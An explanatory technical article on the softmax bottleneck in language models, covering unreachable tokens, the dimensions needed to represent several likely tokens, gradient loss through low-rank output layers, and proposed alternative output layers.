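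More recent measurements suggest that a fairly low rank may capture most of what models predict. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, joined thousands of text openings with thousands of continuations and recorded a model's next-token scores after each pair. Low-rank matrices approximated the resulting tables well in a wide range of models. The narrow output layer can't explain this, since it limits only the scores for a single next token, not how they change over a long continuation. But the tables contain the models' predictions, not the true probabilities, so they may lack subtle dependencies that the models never learned. The approximation also kept improving as the rank rose from 5 to 500.

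### Tokens that can never come first

Tokens like the toy model's middle token can exist in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the output vectors are like pins on a board with a rubber band stretched around them all. The highest-scoring token is the one whose pin lies furthest in the direction of the hidden vector, and that pin always touches the band. A token whose pin lies strictly inside the band can therefore never score highest.

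The area inside the band is the convex hull of the pins. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved that, in any number of dimensions, a token inside the hull gets less probability than at least one token on its edge, so its probability stays below one half. If the vector for *America* lay inside the hull, for instance, a model could never give it a high probability, even after *the United States of*.

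Demeter and colleagues then looked for such words in small recurrent language models that they had trained on Wikipedia articles. Finding the hull exactly took too long in more than ten dimensions, so they used an approximate test. The last two columns of the table show the highest probability that a word ever received on the training text, averaged over the 500 words in each group for which it was highest:

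| Dimensions | Words flagged as inside | Highest probability, flagged words | Highest probability, other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |

The counts are not reliable, because Demeter and colleagues adjusted the test until it flagged at least 1,000 words in each model. The test still found words to which the models gave too little probability. In another of their models, they mixed in probabilities from counts of three-word sequences wherever a flagged word was likely to follow. Perplexity on flagged words in the evaluation text fell from 645.6 to 306.7, but overall perplexity fell only from 67.4 to 67.0.

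An exact search of released models found very few unreachable tokens. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, also allowed for the bias, a learned constant b(x) that many output layers add to each token's score. (In the toy model, a bias of 1 for the middle token would let it win whenever h is between −1 and 1.) A token t is reachable if some hidden vector satisfies the following inequality for every other token i:

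(**w**(i) − **w**(t))·**h** + b(i) − b(t) < 0

Linear programming, a standard method for problems of this kind, can decide whether such a vector exists, but it is slow for a whole vocabulary. Grivas and colleagues therefore tried a shortcut first. They set **h** to the token's own output vector, and if another token scored higher, they reflected **h** across the boundary where the two tie. They repeated this up to 2,500 times and used the exact method only for tokens that had still not won. These are the results:

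| Models | Tested | With unreachable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, including BERT and GPT-2 | 7 | 0 |
| Translation, Helsinki | 32 | 13 |
| Translation, Edinburgh | 82 | 0 |
| Translation, Bergamot project | 25 | 0 |
| Translation, Facebook | 4 | 0 |

The 13 affected models had 427 different unreachable tokens among them. Nearly all were single characters or garbled strings, and only two were recognisable word stems, *erecti* and a capitalised Russian stem meaning "preliminary". A translator can still write words with those stems using other tokens. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same program found no unreachable tokens in two more language models.

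Unreachable tokens are rare because points in a space with many dimensions are seldom surrounded by others. Grivas and colleagues expect none among 10,000 random output vectors with more than about 30 dimensions, and the models they tested had between 256 and 1,024. A reachable token may still be hard to produce, though, because the search shows only that a suitable hidden vector exists, not that the network ever computes it. For some rare tokens, the shortcut search needed thousands of steps. Grivas and colleagues suspect that training, which also searches step by step, may have similar difficulty.

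### One likely token or many

If only the most likely token matters, two dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of any size. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove this in *Lost in Backpropagation* by placing all the output vectors on a circle, as in the example with three tokens. When **h** points along a token's vector, that token scores highest. Making **h** longer raises the token's probability from 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, to as close to 1 as desired, so the model can also give it the right probability.

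The proof doesn't describe a practical model. With 50,000 tokens spaced evenly around the circle, neighbouring vectors almost coincide. To make one token ten times as likely as its neighbour, **h** would need a length of about 290 million.

Most texts also have several good continuations. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) examines how many of the most likely tokens can have accurate probabilities at once. Basri and Jacobs prove that even random output vectors can represent the probabilities of a fairly large number of these tokens accurately, and tests with random and trained output layers support the result. They therefore question whether the bottleneck limits large language models much. They also prove an upper bound on how many probabilities any trained output layer can specify.

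*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) gives the exact number of dimensions a model needs to meet a stricter requirement: for every possible set of k tokens, some hidden vector must make those k equally likely and all others negligible. The model needs 2k dimensions, provided that the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and more tokens than dimensions.

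Four words show why too few dimensions fail. Word analogies suggest that, at least roughly, **king** + **woman** = **queen** + **man**. If this holds exactly for the output vectors, then for any hidden vector

score(king) + score(woman) = score(queen) + score(man)

If the text calls for *king* or *woman* with equal probability and rules out *queen* and *man*, then *king* and *woman* have the same score. The scores of *queen* and *man* must average to that score too, so at least one of those words is at least as likely as *king* or *woman*. Haw-Shiuan Chang and Andrew McCallum described this kind of conflict in 2022.

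Such conflicts are unavoidable below 2k dimensions. By Radon's theorem, any D + 2 points in D dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. A point in the overlap is a weighted average of each group, just as the midpoint between *king* and *woman* is also the midpoint between *queen* and *man*. If every token in one group has the top score, some token in the other must have it too. When D is less than 2k, the smaller group has at most k tokens, so the model can't represent every set of k tokens.

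Zucchet and colleagues use a construction from geometry to show that 2k dimensions are enough. They number the tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give token t the output vector (t, t², t³, …), with 2k entries. A token's score is then a polynomial in t, and the hidden vector holds its coefficients. If k = 2 and the model has to choose tokens 1 and 3, the polynomial −(t − 1)²(t − 3)² works because it is zero for those two tokens and negative for all others. Multiplying it out, and dropping a constant that affects every score equally, gives **h** = (24, −22, 8, −1). Tokens 1 to 4 then score 9, 8, 9 and 0, and all later tokens score less than 0. Multiplying **h** by a large enough number brings the probabilities of tokens 1 and 3 as close to one half as desired. Each extra token in the set adds another squared factor, which requires two more dimensions.

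By this rule, 4,096 dimensions are enough for any set of 2,048 equally likely tokens, and almost no text would need a set that large. But the construction works only if the network computes **h** with extreme precision. Zucchet and colleagues also prove that random output vectors tolerate small errors in **h** if the number of dimensions is proportional to k · log(V/k). They don't give the constant of proportionality, so the theorem doesn't show how many dimensions a real model needs.

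They also trained small transformers on artificial text in which each word depended only on the two words before it, so that they knew the true probabilities. Longer vectors clearly improved predictions where many words could follow but hardly changed them where only one could. For natural text, they used OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true probabilities. The version with 1 billion parameters differed from it more where the next token was more uncertain. That comparison doesn't isolate the output layer's effect, because in their theory, uncertain predictions also take more parameters to store and more training to learn.

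### Training through a narrow layer

The output layer also limits what the rest of the network can learn from its mistakes, and Godey and Artzi argue that this does more harm than the limit on probabilities. After each prediction, training computes an error for every token in the vocabulary. This is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if it was the token that actually came next. The layers below receive these errors only in the form

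sum over all tokens x of error(x) · **w**(x)

This sum compresses V numbers into D, and it can lose all the information in them. In the one-dimensional example, suppose that h = 0 and the middle token is the right answer. The errors are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying them by the weights −1, 0 and 1 gives −1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0, so the lower layers receive no signal even though the prediction was poor. With the three output vectors on a circle, the same errors give a sum that points directly away from the right token's vector, so training moves **h** toward that vector.

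Godey and Artzi measured this loss in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. They treated the errors as a single vector and split it into a part that gets through the output layer and a part that doesn't. The part that doesn't get through had 95% to 99% of the whole vector's length.

The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so more than 1% to 5% of the length survives. By Pythagoras's theorem, if the lost part is 99% as long as the whole, the surviving part is √(1 − 0.99²), or 14%, as long. If the lost part is 95% as long, the surviving part is 31% as long. These figures fit the cosine of 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the errors before and after the loss.

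Any narrow layer has to lose a lot. A random choice of 4,096 directions out of 128,000 would preserve about 18% of a vector's length on average, so trained output layers seem to preserve about as much as a random choice would. A better choice could preserve more. For one Pythia model, Godey and Artzi found that fewer than 1,000 directions could reproduce 70% of the errors in a batch of training text.

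The size of the loss doesn't measure the harm it does. Training still computes the correct gradient for every parameter. The lost part consists of changes to the scores that no small change to **h** could produce with the output vectors fixed. Training still uses the full list of errors to update the output vectors. Measuring the harm requires training models with output layers of different widths.

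### Eight models with different output layers

Godey and Artzi trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters. All had the same six transformer layers, 4,096 numbers wide, and the same vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They differed only in the output matrix, which was a product of two smaller matrices with an inner dimension, and so a maximum rank, of between 32 and 4,096. Each model trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives average scores on six tests for five of the models, both as a plain average and with Godey and Artzi's weights:

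| Output rank | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.03 | 41.37 |
| 256 | 49.07 | 47.17 |
| 1,024 | 50.37 | 48.52 |
| 2,048 | 50.51 | 48.86 |
| 4,096 | 50.77 | 49.41 |

The rank-4,096 model matched the rank-32 model's final prediction error after only 700 million tokens, so it learned about 16 times as fast. But no practical model has an output layer as narrow as 32. Doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096, a range that real models use, raised the weighted average score by 0.55 points and the plain average by 0.26. On one of the six tests, a set of science questions, the score fell by 2.5 points. Such small differences in test scores could be due to chance, because each rank had only one training run. The prediction error is stronger evidence that the last doubling helped, because Godey and Artzi report clear gaps between all eight models throughout training.

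A wider output matrix also has more parameters. The models ranged from 1.8 to 2.0 billion parameters, and going from rank 2,048 to 4,096 alone added about 110 million. Godey and Artzi reply that it is unclear whether parameters in embedding tables should count when predicting a model's performance, and that the gaps are much larger than such differences in size would suggest. This is convincing for the 16-fold difference in speed, since a model with 10% more parameters doesn't normally learn 16 times as fast. It is less convincing for the last half point, where a fairer comparison would be a model with rank 2,048 and 110 million extra parameters elsewhere.

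A low rank both rules out some probabilities and blocks error signals, and the eight models also can't show which of these does the harm. To separate the two effects, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats a single token. They proved that two dimensions are enough to predict it almost perfectly. They then trained a transformer with 576 dimensions on 41 million tokens of this language, using vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 tokens. It learned the language easily with the smaller vocabularies but failed with the largest at every learning rate they tried.

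The failure shows that a model may not learn something even though its output layer could express it. It is weaker evidence that lost error signals caused it. The amount of training text stayed the same, so a larger vocabulary meant fewer examples of each token. Every text repeated one token 64 times. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token occurred about 300 times, so a typical token appeared in about five texts. With a vocabulary of 1,024, each appeared in about 625. Training the largest version for longer would show how much of the failure came from a lack of examples.

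### Other output layers

One remedy is to make the vectors longer, but this adds parameters for every token in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues report that using more than several hundred dimensions didn't help the recurrent models of the time, and they warn of overfitting. They propose a mixture of softmaxes instead. The network computes several hidden vectors, turns each into a full set of probabilities, and takes a weighted average of the results.

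The one-dimensional example shows why this helps. A single softmax can't make the first and last tokens likely while keeping the middle one unlikely. With h = 5, the last token has a probability of 99.3%, and with h = −5, the first token does. Averaging the two sets of probabilities gives 49.7%, 0.7% and 49.7%. In the same way, one softmax could give *king* a high probability and another could do so for *woman*. Averaging the hidden vectors before a single softmax wouldn't work, because 5 and −5 average to 0.

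On the Penn Treebank, the mixture lowered the perplexity of a leading recurrent model from 57.3 to 54.4, with slightly fewer parameters. But it has to score every token in the vocabulary once for each softmax, which takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. It also can't make a token inside the convex hull the most probable one. In the toy model, the middle token never gets a higher probability than both of the others in any of the softmaxes, and it can't in their average either.

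A remedy that needs less computation keeps the hidden vector as it is and changes the formula that turns scores into probabilities. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) applies a learned increasing function to every score, and *Sigsoftmax* (2018) replaces the softmax's exponential with a different function. Both can raise the rank of the log-probabilities. But applying the same increasing function to every score doesn't change their order, so a token that could never rank first still can't.

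*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes a correction that can be applied to a trained model without retraining it. Programs that generate text by drawing tokens at random usually discard those below some probability, because models tend to make bad tokens slightly too probable. But if a bad token has a higher probability than a good one, no cut-off can remove only the bad one. The method uses the output matrix to work out which probabilities the bottleneck could have distorted, and can then keep the good token and discard the bad one.

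A recent alternative, *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026), has no separate output vector for each token. It uses several hash functions to give every token a unique signature, as some hashed input tables do. For example, *cat* might be 12, 40, 56 and *map* 99, 40, 3. The model predicts the first number of the next token's signature, updates its hidden vector with that prediction, then predicts the second number, and so on. A token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its numbers, rescaled so that signatures belonging to no token get zero. Because tokens can share numbers, a larger vocabulary doesn't require a larger table.

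Xue and colleagues compared this design with ordinary transformers that had extra layers to make up for the difference in parameters. With about a billion parameters, the version with four hash functions did better on eight of ten tests. On LAMBADA, it scored 35.3%, compared with 30.7% for the ordinary transformer. With about 140 million parameters, it did better on only three of the ten. The gains don't show that the ordinary output layer was the obstacle, because the design also changes the input table, and tokens that share a number also share what the model learns about it.

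None of these designs removes the limit on error signals. Godey and Artzi point out that the signal returning to a hidden vector of D numbers also has only D numbers, whatever comes after that vector. A different formula might still preserve a more useful part of the errors, but the earlier proposals didn't aim for that. Tokarchuk and Niculae avoided the softmax entirely by training translation models to output a vector, with random embeddings as targets, but these models scored lower than ordinary ones. Godey and Artzi also tried to improve the signal without changing the output layer, by pushing the output matrix towards independent directions, adding a penalty for misaligned updates, and sending the errors back through a different matrix. All three methods made training slower.
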